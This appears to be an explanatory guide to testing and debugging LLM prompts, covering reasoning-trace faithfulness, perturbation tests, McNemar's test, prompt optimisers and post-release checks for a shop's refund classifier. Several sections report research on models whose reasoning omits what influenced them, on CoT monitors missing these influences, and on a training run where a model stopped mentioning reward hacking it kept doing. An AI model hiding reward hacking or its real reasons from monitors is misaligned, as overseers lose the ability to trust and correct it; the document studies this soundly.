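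Checks can also reject valid requests. On 23 January 2026, developers who mixed traffic from different cloud platforms got "invalid signature" errors from Claude. Anthropic's *Elevated errors* (2026) records a fix within hours, but conversations from that period could still fail later if they moved to another platform.

By contrast, OpenAI's investigation of its Codex agent in October 2025 found no single large cause. Tibo (2025), in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, reports that performance fell with each compaction, in which the model summarises a long conversation and starts again from the summary. More sessions were using compaction over time, and some summaries were summaries of earlier summaries. Compaction isn't designed to remove reasoning, but it can lose some of the same information, such as why the model rejected an approach. OpenAI changed how repeated compaction works and advised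 users to keep conversations short.

### Checking that the reasoning arrives

A harness can detect dropped reasoning, even when the text is encrypted, by counting the reasoning blocks it receives and comparing that count with the number in its next request. Cursor added alerts for dropped reasoning after seeing how much Codex depended on it. The check should run on the request as it leaves the harness, after any database or library has handled it, and should cover a session that has been idle and then continued for several turns.

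This check can't detect an effort setting or output limit that is too low, because the harness may return everything the model wrote even when the model wrote too little. OpenAI suggests that developers reserve at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and output when they first try its reasoning models, then adjust the limit to what their prompts use.

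## Whether reading the reasoning reveals the fault

If the harness returns the reasoning intact, a developer can try to find a fault by reading it. VentureBeat's *Google's Gemini transparency cut leaves enterprise developers debugging blind* describes developers who used Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning to see where its logic went wrong, until Google stopped showing it in full. In the forum thread *Massive Regression*, one of them recalls many traces in which a model misunderstood the requirements or failed to process a document.

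This method depends on faithfulness, the degree to which a trace shows what produced the answer. Suppose the shop's model labels the lamp message "other" and writes "The customer reports a billing problem but does not ask for money back". The developer would probably add a sentence about double charges to the prompt. But if the model chose "other" because the last example had that label, the new sentence may not help.

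### Examples whose answer was always (A)

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions from 13 BIG-Bench Hard tasks. They reordered the options in the worked examples so that the right answer was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often on new questions, even when it was wrong, and explained the choice with reasons other than the pattern in the examples.

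One question asked whether a sentence about the footballer Wayne Rooney shooting "from outside the eighteen" was plausible. With ordinary examples, the model identified "the eighteen" as the eighteen-yard box and answered correctly. When the examples were biased toward (A), "implausible", it wrote that the phrase probably belonged to American football or golf. Suggesting a wrong answer in the prompt also lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy by as much as 36 points. The researchers read 426 explanations that supported biased answers, and only one mentioned the bias.

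Duzan and Cooper Stickland (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings*, ran a similar test on seven reasoning models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and Kimi K2 Thinking. They used 100 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult benchmark. In the examples, the right answers were either in random positions or always in the same one. The reasoning in the examples was the same in both versions and never named a letter, so only the positions differed.

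The pattern changed 10% to 34% of the answers, depending on the model and the prompt format. A monitor based on GPT-5 was given the position to look for and then checked the traces. It found signs of the pattern in only 5% of the changed answers for six of the models, but in 75% for Grok 3 Mini.

The 5% may be somewhat too low. The models got only 7% to 31% of these questions right without the pattern, so they were often guessing. Some answers may have changed by chance, in which case the pattern had no influence that could appear in the trace.

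The same kind of pattern had almost no effect on easier questions. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) gave ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro three medical examples whose answer was always B. When the right answer to the next question was not B, the models chose B at most 2% of the time. These models got about 90% of the ordinary questions right, so they may have had less need of a clue. The two experiments differ in other ways, but hidden patterns probably matter most when the model is unsure.

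### Hints that a model uses without mentioning

Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, measured the faithfulness of reasoning traces with six kinds of hint. They asked each question with and without a hint and, where the hint changed the answer, checked whether the trace mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%.

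Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, used the same six categories on 12 open-weight reasoning models and 498 questions. The measure was:

$$\text{faithfulness rate} = \frac{\text{answers changed by the hint whose trace acknowledges it}}{\text{answers changed by the hint}}$$

The average was 69.7%, with individual models between 39.7% and 89.9%. The rate also varied by hint. (The table leaves out the sixth kind, which moved the suggested answer to position A without adding any text.)

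| What the hint claimed | Faithfulness rate |
|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata contains this answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| A stolen answer key contains this answer | 79.4% |

The models' reasoning was least likely to mention the influence of their own earlier answers. Developers are most likely to introduce this influence by accident, because any chat history contains those answers.

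The evidence doesn't yet show that newer models are more faithful. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, compared with 39% in the earlier one, but Young attributes the gap to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model. A second scoring method raised the average across all 12 models from 69.7% to 82.6%, so the exact percentages are not very reliable.

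The trace is still a better place to look for the fault than the final answer. A keyword search found references to the hint in about 87.5% of traces but 28.6% of final answers. For gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 93.0% and zero. Young interprets this gap as models suppressing what they had recognised, but the prompt asked the models to select exactly one answer, and a short reply has little room for an explanation.

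A model's explanation of its answer may leave out what caused the answer. Afolabi and colleagues tested Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini on medical questions with an added line that named a wrong option as correct. The models followed this hint 74% to 85% of the time. Claude mentioned it in 51% of its explanations, while ChatGPT and Gemini almost never did.

An agent's reasoning can be harder to check because much of what the agent reads comes from tools. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) compared the same cues in a user's message and in a tool result. All 15 open-weight models were more likely to follow a cue without mentioning it when it came from the tool. So if a note in the shop's customer database sways a refund decision, the trace may be less likely to mention it than if the customer had written the same words. Higher reasoning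 effort reduced the problem for the gpt-oss models but not consistently for others.

### Changing a step to see whether it matters

A trace can also contain steps that have no effect on the answer. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, looked for such steps with a perturbation test:

1. They took a question that the model had answered correctly in at least three steps.
2. They changed one step, for example by replacing a 2 with a 7 or reversing a conclusion.
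3. They deleted everything after that step.
4. They had the model continue from there and compared its new answer with the original.

The model could ignore the change and carry on with its original reasoning, notice the mistake and correct it, or carry the mistake forward to a wrong answer. These are the results for Gemma 2, a model with 9 billion parameters:

| Questions | Accuracy without changes | Ignored | Corrected | Carried forward |
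|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school maths) | 86.5% | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
| MMLU (subject knowledge) | 74.8% | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 57.9% | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% |

The harder the questions were for the model, the more often a changed step led to a wrong answer. On the easy maths problems, the model nearly always got the right answer even when its reasoning contained a wrong number.

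Jia and Mu's first comparison was flawed because they had changed numbers only in GSM8K and words in the other two datasets, so they added tests with the types of change swapped. Changed numbers carried forward 64.5% of the time in hard multi-step arithmetic, compared with 3.9% in GSM8K. Misleading statements in GSM8K solutions carried forward only 6.5% of the time. Difficulty clearly mattered more than the type of change.

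The split between "ignored" and "corrected" is much less certain, because it changed greatly with the wording of the instructions to the language model that sorted the results. The "carried forward" figures are more reliable, though human checkers found a rate of 24% instead of 44% on a random sample from BIG-Bench Hard. That was still above MMLU's 15% and GSM8K's zero.

A developer who finds a wrong number in the trace of an easy question may therefore not have found the cause of the wrong answer. Such a number is more likely to be the cause on a hard question. Early mistakes carried forward most often, at a rate of 33.5% in the first quarter of the trace and 22.5% in the last, partly because more steps can build on them.

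Training for reasoning seemed to weaken the effect. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output carried forward only 16.8% of the changes on BIG-Bench Hard. Jia and Mu tested no model with more than 9 billion parameters. If the effect depends on how hard a task is for the model, a frontier model may barely need its written steps on tasks that were hard for Gemma.

Tests of this kind can also mislead. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, corrupted the last third of worked GSM8K solutions and gave them to a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, and accuracy fell by 76 points. Most of these solutions end with a line such as "The answer is 24". When that line was removed before the same corruption was applied, accuracy fell by only 4 points. The model had mainly been copying the stated answer, so the 76-point drop does not show that the last steps matter most.

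Jia and Mu avoid most of this problem by deleting the rest of the trace, including its final line. One of their changes inserts a confident wrong answer, which a model could copy, but their changes to numbers don't, and those showed the largest effect of difficulty. Larger models also copied less. When correct reasoning ended with a wrong answer line, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 followed that line only about 1% of the time.

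### When the trace does show the cause

Traces are often informative despite these results. In another of Duzan and Cooper Stickland's tests, reasoning models chose a Python library for a programming task. The prompt included an irrelevant remark, such as a concern about how a project treated its contributors. When the remark changed the choice, the monitor found the reason in the trace 93% of the time.

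The monitor did far worse on everyday choices, such as which flight to book. A passing remark about an airline's labour practices could change the model's choice, but the monitor detected such influences only 16% of the time.

Detection improved when the model had to reason to use the remark. For example, the researchers replaced a direct statement that an airline's parent company had broken wage laws with a chain of companies connecting the airline to the violation, and scattered the links through the prompt. Without written reasoning, most models could no longer connect the facts once the chain reached 6 links, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 could no longer do so at 15. On the remarks that could be rewritten this way, detection rose from 12% to 51%. For Opus, it rose from 6% to 76%.

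This agrees with the perturbation test. If a model can't reach its answer without working through the steps, those steps and any mistakes in them are likely to appear in the trace. Even so, the monitor missed about half of the changed choices.

An instruction meant to correct the fault can make it harder to detect. Duzan and Cooper Stickland told the models to base everyday choices on practical factors such as price and timing, and not on details the user mentioned in passing. Detection fell from 16% to 5%, but those details changed the models' choices almost as often as before. A developer who checked this fix by reading traces would think it had worked much better than it had.

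### A penalty that reached the written reasoning

Training can have a similar effect. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for reward hacking (scoring well without doing the task properly) was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the figures, which Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

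During training, hacking-related terms became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking became 26% more frequent in the solutions. The share of hacks that the model never mentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the signs of hacking track the actual number of hacks, a run that began with 1,000 hacks, 112 of them unmentioned, would end with 1,260, about 459 of them unmentioned. Unmentioned hacks would roughly quadruple, but hacks mentioned at least once would fall only from 888 to about 801, so much of the 61% drop probably came from the model using fewer such terms when it did discuss a hack.

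In a comparable run where the penalty was computed without the reasoning, the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning hacking in the affected run, although that run was small and not part of any production model. Google cites the accident as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

Even without such penalties, a model's reasoning may omit what influenced its answer. Chen and colleagues trained models in settings that rewarded following a hint, and the models mentioned the hints in fewer than 2% of cases.

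Customers usually can't tell whether training has affected a trace in this way, and many can't read the full trace. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) notes that GPT-5 returns only a summary of its reasoning. The Claude models in Duzan and Cooper Stickland's tests also returned only summaries, so some influences may have appeared in the original reasoning but not in the summary.

Future reasoning traces may also show less of a model's computation. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays a report that OpenAI's Astra uses "recurrent depth", which lets a model do some of its reasoning outside the usual written steps.

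### Which faults require changing the input

Reading the trace works best when the fault lies in a step that the model had to write down. If the shop's model calculates the wrong refund, the trace may show that it used the price of two lamps, skipped a discount or never received the order record. The developer can check each of these against the order. A trace can also show that the model applied the wrong standard, as when models rejected a reasonable conclusion about birds because it was not certain. It can also show that the model hit the token limit halfway through the options.

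Reading the reasoning is a poor way to find influences that the model can act on without mentioning, such as label bias from the examples, the position of the right answers, an earlier answer in the chat history or a stray remark from the customer. The model may also lean towards an answer from the start and then write reasons for it. The researchers knew about the hidden influences in these experiments because they ran the same question with and without them, and a developer has to do the same. For the lamp message, that means moving the "refund" example to the end and running the prompt several times. If the label changes consistently, the order of the examples affects it, whatever reasons the model gives.

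A suspicious sentence in a trace is still worth following up, but its absence may mean very little. Suppose that example order causes 20% of the shop's wrong labels, and that traces mention the order in 5% of those cases and never otherwise. After reading a trace that doesn't mention it, the developer should lower the probability that order was the cause from 20% only to

$$\frac{0.20 \times 0.95}{0.20 \times 0.95 + 0.80} \approx 19\%$$

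If traces revealed the influence 93% of the time, as they did for the choice of Python library, a trace that didn't mention it would lower the probability to about 2%.

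## How to test prompts and trace a failure to its cause

Moving one example and rerunning the lamp message can show what affected that one answer. To learn whether the new order is better for its other customers, the shop needs a larger test in which the order of the examples is the only difference between two runs.

### The test procedure

1. Collect a fixed set of real messages, including awkward ones and past failures, and have people label them. If one message in ten is a refund request, a random sample of 1,000 contains only about 100, so the shop should add more and score them separately.
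2. Put some of the messages aside until the prompt is finished.
3. Prepare two baselines: the plain instruction without examples, and the full prompt with reasoning off or at its lowest effort. If the full prompt does worse than the first baseline, its examples are doing harm.
4. Run every variant on the same messages with the same model version, settings and output limit. Store each request exactly as the harness sends it.
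5. Run each variant several times to see how much the answers vary by chance.
6. Count the flips as well as the average, and score each type of message and each requirement separately.

The model version in step 4 is easy to neglect. *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025) checked 72 security and software engineering papers for nine common faults in research on language models, and every paper had at least one. One fault is giving only a model's name, which can cover several versions. *Chasing Shadows* recommends recording the exact version or, if that isn't possible, the date of access.

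### Why the same request gives different answers

Many models have a temperature setting, which controls how randomly they pick each token. At a temperature of 0, a model always picks the most probable token, yet the same request often gives different outputs. *GYROval* (2026) describes an experiment in which Thinking Machines Lab ran a large open-weight model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different outputs.

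Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces the problem to rounding. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, but if it cancels the two large numbers first, it gets 0.1. A server processes many customers' requests together, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the chip adds numbers. The probabilities therefore shift slightly with the server's load, which can change which token is chosen when two are almost tied. With software that keeps the order the same for every batch size, all 1,000 outputs were identical.

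Such differences can grow larger in reasoning models. According to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a tiny rounding difference in an early token can lead to a different chain of thought. *M-GATE* (2026) notes that accuracy can vary by a few points between repeated runs, especially for reasoning models, some of which don't accept a temperature of 0.

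A prompt's average success rate can stay stable across runs while its results on individual items change. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) ran GPT-5 three times with the same few-shot prompt. The success rate stayed close to 96%, but only 33 of the 43 items had the same number of valid test cases in every run.

The shop should therefore rerun the old prompt before blaming an edit for a flip. In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, Mitra and Mahmud (2026) reran an unchanged prompt with GPT-4o-mini on 42 questions, and one result changed. Editing a different prompt changed ten results, so chance probably explains few of those ten.

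If the shop runs each prompt five times on every message, it can see whether a message's right answers fell from five to none or only from three to two. It shouldn't treat five runs of 1,000 messages as 5,000 independent results, because runs of the same message tend to agree. A simple solution is to count a message as right if most of its runs are right.

### McNemar's test

To compare two prompts, the shop can ignore the messages that both get right or both get wrong. Let b be the number that were right with the old prompt and wrong with the new one, and c the number that went the other way. If the prompts are equally accurate, a flip is as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. McNemar's test measures how far the flips depart from an even split:

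$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

When the prompts are equally accurate, the result exceeds 3.84 only about 5% of the time, so researchers commonly treat a higher value as evidence of a real difference.

When the small medical model MedGemma reasoned step by step, 750 answers got worse and 512 got better:

$$\frac{(750-512)^2}{750+512} = \frac{238^2}{1262} \approx 45$$

This is far above 3.84, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. When Qwen3-32B used its built-in thinking on the instruction-following benchmark IFEval, about 37 results got worse and 25 got better:

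$$\frac{(37-25)^2}{37+25} = \frac{12^2}{62} \approx 2.3$$

This is inconclusive. Thinking may have lowered accuracy, but an equally uneven split would be common if it had no effect.

The two results differ mainly because of sample size. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026), which compares 27 prompt conditions on the same 164 programming problems, reports the ratio b/c alongside McNemar's test. Here, that ratio is 1.46 for the medical questions and 1.48 for the instructions, so the flips were almost equally lopsided, but the medical test had 20 times as many. At a ratio of 1.48, the instruction test would need about 103 flips to pass 3.84.

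An inconclusive result therefore doesn't mean that a change is harmless. *Judging the Judges* (2026) presents such results as no evidence of an effect at its sample size of 400, rather than as evidence of no effect. The shop's two-point gain from the first section is also inconclusive, because 90 messages got better and 70 got worse, which gives 20²/160 = 2.5.

The formula is unreliable when there are few flips. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) uses an exact coin-toss calculation instead when there are fewer than 25 flips. If nine messages get worse and three get better, the formula gives an 8% chance of a split at least this uneven, but the exact calculation gives 15%.

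Testing many edits also produces false successes. If the shop tries 20 edits that have no effect, and the results are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes the 5% test. The shop should retest any edit that passes on new messages before trusting the result.

### How many messages a test needs

Passing 3.84 once is a weaker result than it sounds. If the true difference is just large enough to reach that value, a second test of the same size has only about an even chance of reaching it again. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, recommends planning for an 80% chance. For answers that are either right or wrong, the formula for the number of messages comes to

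$$N \approx 7.85 \times \frac{f - d^2}{d^2}$$

where f is the share of messages that flip and d is the difference in accuracy. If 16% of the shop's messages flip, as in the earlier table, it needs these numbers:

| Difference in accuracy | Messages needed |
|---|---|
| 1 point | about 12,600 |
| 2 points | about 3,100 |
| 5 points | about 490 |
| 10 points | about 120 |

A set of 1,000 messages is therefore large enough to detect a five-point change but too small to detect a two-point one. Repeated runs help because they reduce chance variation, which lowers f without changing d.

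Testing both prompts on the same messages reduces the number of items needed. On 40 comparisons from a public leaderboard, Kotawala calculated that a formula for separate samples would typically require 2.15 times as many items. Standard calculators can also understate the number needed for a paired test. In Kotawala's example, comparing 65% with 60% required 1,028 items, but three of five common formulas and tools led to 515 after a plausible-looking adjustment for pairing.

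### Scores for each type of message

One failed message is weak evidence that a prompt has got worse, and the overall average doesn't show which customers got worse answers. In *CASPER*, Muse, Briand and colleagues (2026) therefore test "slices", groups of related cases on which a system mostly succeeds or mostly fails. The shop could use separate slices for missing parcels, stolen cards and messages with a negation.

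Slices have fewer messages, so their scores are noisier, and checking 20 slices creates the same risk of false alarms as checking 20 edits. The shop should choose a few important slices in advance.

Replies also need a separate score for each requirement. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) wrote 20 requirements for each of three tasks. One requirement was to remind travellers about visas. They checked outputs against each requirement with a script or a language model. Where they compared the language model's judgments with people's, the two agreed 95.6% of the time.

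Each prompt stated only some of the requirements. In 41.1% of cases, the models still met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. The shop might rely on such behavior without ever noticing, for example if its model happens not to promise delivery dates. It should test for this behavior even though the prompt doesn't mention it. Writing every requirement into the prompt is a poor alternative, because it lowered performance by as much as 19% in tests on models from 2024 and early 2025.

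### Changing one thing at a time

Once the shop has found a group of failures, it can vary the request step by step:

| Change | What it helps to find |
|---|---|
| Replay the stored request several times | Whether the failure is stable |
| Shuffle the examples | A bias from their order |
| Remove all the examples, then groups or single ones | Harmful examples |
| Remove lines of the prompt one at a time | A harmful instruction, such as the word limits in Claude Code |
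| Turn reasoning off or change the effort | Errors that reasoning causes or prevents |
| Read the raw output before the parser | A cut-off answer or a harness bug |

The replay has to use the exact stored request. If the shop rebuilds the prompt from its template, the harness may choose different examples or insert today's stock level, and the fault may disappear for no obvious reason. If a stable failure stops when the shop replays the identical request, something outside the request, such as the model version, has probably changed. The shop can no longer replay a failure once the provider retires the model version that produced it.

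Changing one thing at a time can miss faults that two changes cause together. Step-by-step reasoning lowered MedGemma's accuracy when the prompt had no examples but raised it when the prompt had three. If a release changed both the examples and the reasoning effort, the shop should test all four combinations of old and new settings.

### A refund failure from symptom to cause

Suppose the shop releases a new version on Monday, and by Thursday customers whose parcels never arrived are complaining that nobody has answered their refund requests. The release added two examples, both labeled "other", to the end of the prompt and lowered the reasoning effort set in the harness.

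On the fixed set of 1,000 messages, accuracy fell from 88% to 86%. The drop was much larger among the set's 120 refund requests about missing parcels, where the number of right answers fell from 108 to 78. For these requests, 33 answers changed from right to wrong and 3 from wrong to right, so McNemar's test gives a statistic of 30²/36 = 25, which makes chance a very unlikely explanation.

The shop replays 20 of the failed requests five times each, and 17 of those requests give "other" every time. The reasoning traces contain sentences such as "The customer is asking about a delivery". These sentences describe the mistake but don't explain why the model began making it on Monday.

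Next, the shop runs the 120 messages with every combination of the two changes:

| | Old examples | New examples |
|---|---|---|
| **Old effort** | 108 right | 81 right |
| **New effort** | 106 right | 78 right |

The new examples account for nearly all of the loss. They could have caused it by making "other" more common, by putting that label last or by asking about delivery times. Moving them to the start of the prompt leaves 80 messages correctly labelled, so their position isn't the main problem. Replacing them with two "other" questions about opening hours, in the same place, brings the number back to 106. That test keeps the balance of labels the same, so the likely cause is the subject of the examples.

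All the examples that mentioned a parcel had the label "other", so the model apparently associated parcels with that label. The shop adds the example "My parcel never came and I want my money back" with the label "refund", and the model then labels 110 of the 120 messages correctly. Because the shop used those 120 messages to guide the edit, it still has to check the new prompt on the messages it put aside and on the other slices.

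### Catalogues of prompt defects

A checklist can catch some faults before any test. Tian, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Prompt Defects in LLM Systems*, sort defects into six groups and suggest a remedy for each type:

- **Specification and intent**, such as two instructions that conflict.
- **Input and content**, such as a false statement in the prompt.
- **Structure and formatting**, such as a code block that never closes.
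- **Context and memory**, such as an early instruction that no longer fits in the context window.
- **Performance and efficiency**, such as more examples than the task needs.
- **Maintainability and engineering**, such as a fix to one copy of a prompt that misses another copy.

The last group is the easiest to overlook because the prompt may work perfectly today. It includes poor documentation, because a new colleague may delete an odd phrase from the prompt without knowing that someone added it to prevent a bug.

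Tian and colleagues distinguish checking a prompt's text from running the prompt on a model. A person can spot a contradiction by reading the prompt, but must run it to find out whether a particular model handles the contradiction correctly. They therefore tie each defect to a specific model and its settings, and expect the list of defects to change as models improve.

The catalogue treats examples mainly as a matter of cost and speed and has no entry for the balance or order of their labels. Tian and colleagues built it from research papers and industry guidelines, and it doesn't give the frequency of each defect. A developer can use it to think of possible causes but not to judge which is most likely.

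### Prompt optimisers

A prompt optimiser automates the editing. One model rewrites the prompt based on another model's errors, and the software tests the new prompt and repeats the process. Mitra and Mahmud used GPT-5 to improve prompts for GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1 Mini, two older models without built-in reasoning, in up to three rounds. From the second round on, they also showed GPT-5 which answers its previous edit had corrected or made wrong.

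An optimiser edited 17 prompts, using validation questions to guide its edits. Accuracy rose by an average of 7.9 points on those questions, but by only 5.2 points on test questions the optimiser had not used. Of the 12 prompts that improved on the validation questions, three did slightly worse on the test questions.

The averages also hid many answers that changed between right and wrong. On 49 legal questions, GPT-4o-mini made nine new errors and corrected eight old ones, for a net loss of one right answer. Mitra and Mahmud report such counts for nine combinations of model and benchmark. Only two show a clear change by McNemar's exact test, and both are gains of more than 20 points. The other seven may include real effects that the test sets were too small to confirm.

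Telling GPT-5 about the flips made its edits less disruptive. In a small experiment on the legal questions, 3.1 of 25 answers changed per round with this information and 5.2 without it. Test accuracy fell by more than five points either way.

An optimiser with access to the test questions can produce a very high but misleading score. In another run on legal questions, the starting prompt got 44 of 64 right. The optimised prompt got 47 right when the optimiser had no access to those questions, and 61 when it received them as feedback. A person who edits the prompt to fix the test errors creates the same problem, so the shop should leave some messages unread until the end.

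Even unseen questions can overstate how well a prompt works if they come from the same source as the questions used to develop it. *TextReg* (2026) describes optimised prompts that grow long and fill up with narrow rules. These prompts may do well on unseen questions of the same kind but fail on harder or slightly different ones. The shop's final test should therefore include messages from a later month.

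Zhang and colleagues compared three optimisers with two simple baselines, a step-by-step instruction and worked examples. They tested three small models on five tasks each. The best optimiser significantly beat the better baseline in only five of the 15 combinations. In one of those five, the optimised prompt beat the step-by-step instruction by 6.9 points but scored 1.2 points lower than the prompt the optimiser had started from. The optimisation hadn't produced the gain, so the starting prompt should also be a baseline.

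The optimisers tended to help more when a model's mistakes resembled each other. This suggests they work better on one recurring fault than on several unrelated ones, though the evidence is only a correlation.

### After release

An unchanged prompt can start to fail when the model changes. Yang and colleagues ran the same prompts on successive versions of GPT-4o and Llama 3, and performance on a requirement got worse in 22.9% of cases. Drops of more than 20% were almost twice as common for requirements that the prompt didn't state. Between the May and August 2024 versions, GPT-4o became 48% less likely to write text that was easy to skim.

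Behaviour can also change in one model version and change back in a later one. *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026) gave Claude models Python code whose documentation contained small tests. Haiku 3 kept all the tests, Haiku 3.5 deleted all of them and Haiku 4.5 kept them again. An update that raises average accuracy can still break answers that had been right. Mitra and Mahmud cite a 2024 study of toxicity detection in which 87.9% of the updates that improved accuracy broke some.

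The shop should therefore stay on a fixed model version where the provider allows it and test the next version before switching. The *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes a small frozen set of important cases and past failures. The software runs these tests automatically whenever the model, prompt template, retrieval method or main documents change. It checks for new factual errors and broken rules rather than for identical wording, and the team then accepts the change or reverts it.

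A staged release limits the damage from faults that the tests miss. The shop might first send 5% of messages to the new version. Because the two versions then handle different customers, McNemar's test doesn't apply, and detecting a difference takes more messages. The shop can instead run both versions on the same messages and act only on the old version's answers. This keeps the comparison paired and protects customers from the new version's faults, but it doubles the number of calls.

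User reports can expose problems that no test covers. After the Claude Code incident, Anthropic credited users who sent feedback through the program or posted specific, reproducible examples. A complaint that the model "got worse" is much harder to use. A feedback button that attaches the stored request would let the shop replay the failure immediately.

Simple checks can run all the time. Suppose 10% of the shop's 1,000 daily messages are normally refund requests. On most days, chance alone would move that share only between about 8% and 12%, so a fall to 6% is worth investigating. Customers may have asked for fewer refunds, which the shop can check by labelling a sample of messages by hand. Only the hand-labelled sample would reveal errors that cancel out, such as 20 missed refund requests and 20 other messages wrongly marked as refund requests.

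### Costs and blind spots

With 1,000 test messages and eight examples in the prompt, the costs compare as follows:

| Method | Cost | What it can't detect |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the prompt with a catalogue | Staff time | Faults that appear only when a model runs the prompt |
| Running two prompts once | 2,000 calls | Which flips are due to chance |
| Running two prompts five times | 10,000 calls | Faults on messages unlike those in the set |
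| Removing each example in turn | 9,000 calls | A fault that two examples share |
| Replaying 20 failures five times | 100 calls | How common the fault is |
| Prompt optimiser | $0.21 to $4.80 per benchmark for Mitra and Mahmud | Whether the prompt works on other kinds of message |
| Counting labels after release | Almost nothing | Errors that cancel out |

The optimiser's costs are low partly because Mitra and Mahmud used small datasets and cheap models. The same test can cost far more with a reasoning model. For example, 10,000 calls at 8,000 thinking tokens each use 80 million tokens, which would cost $800 at an assumed price of $10 per million. Replaying known failures is cheap enough to do after every edit, but five full runs make more sense just before a release.

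When even one full run is too expensive, a team has to choose what to test first. CASPER runs a few cases from each slice on the new version and compares the logs with those from the old one. It uses changes such as unusual jumps between stages of the work to estimate which slices have probably got worse, and puts those first. On software repair tasks, this ordering found the affected slices more effectively than a random order at every budget Muse and colleagues tried. A slice near the bottom of the list may still have got worse, and the team won't know unless it runs that slice too.
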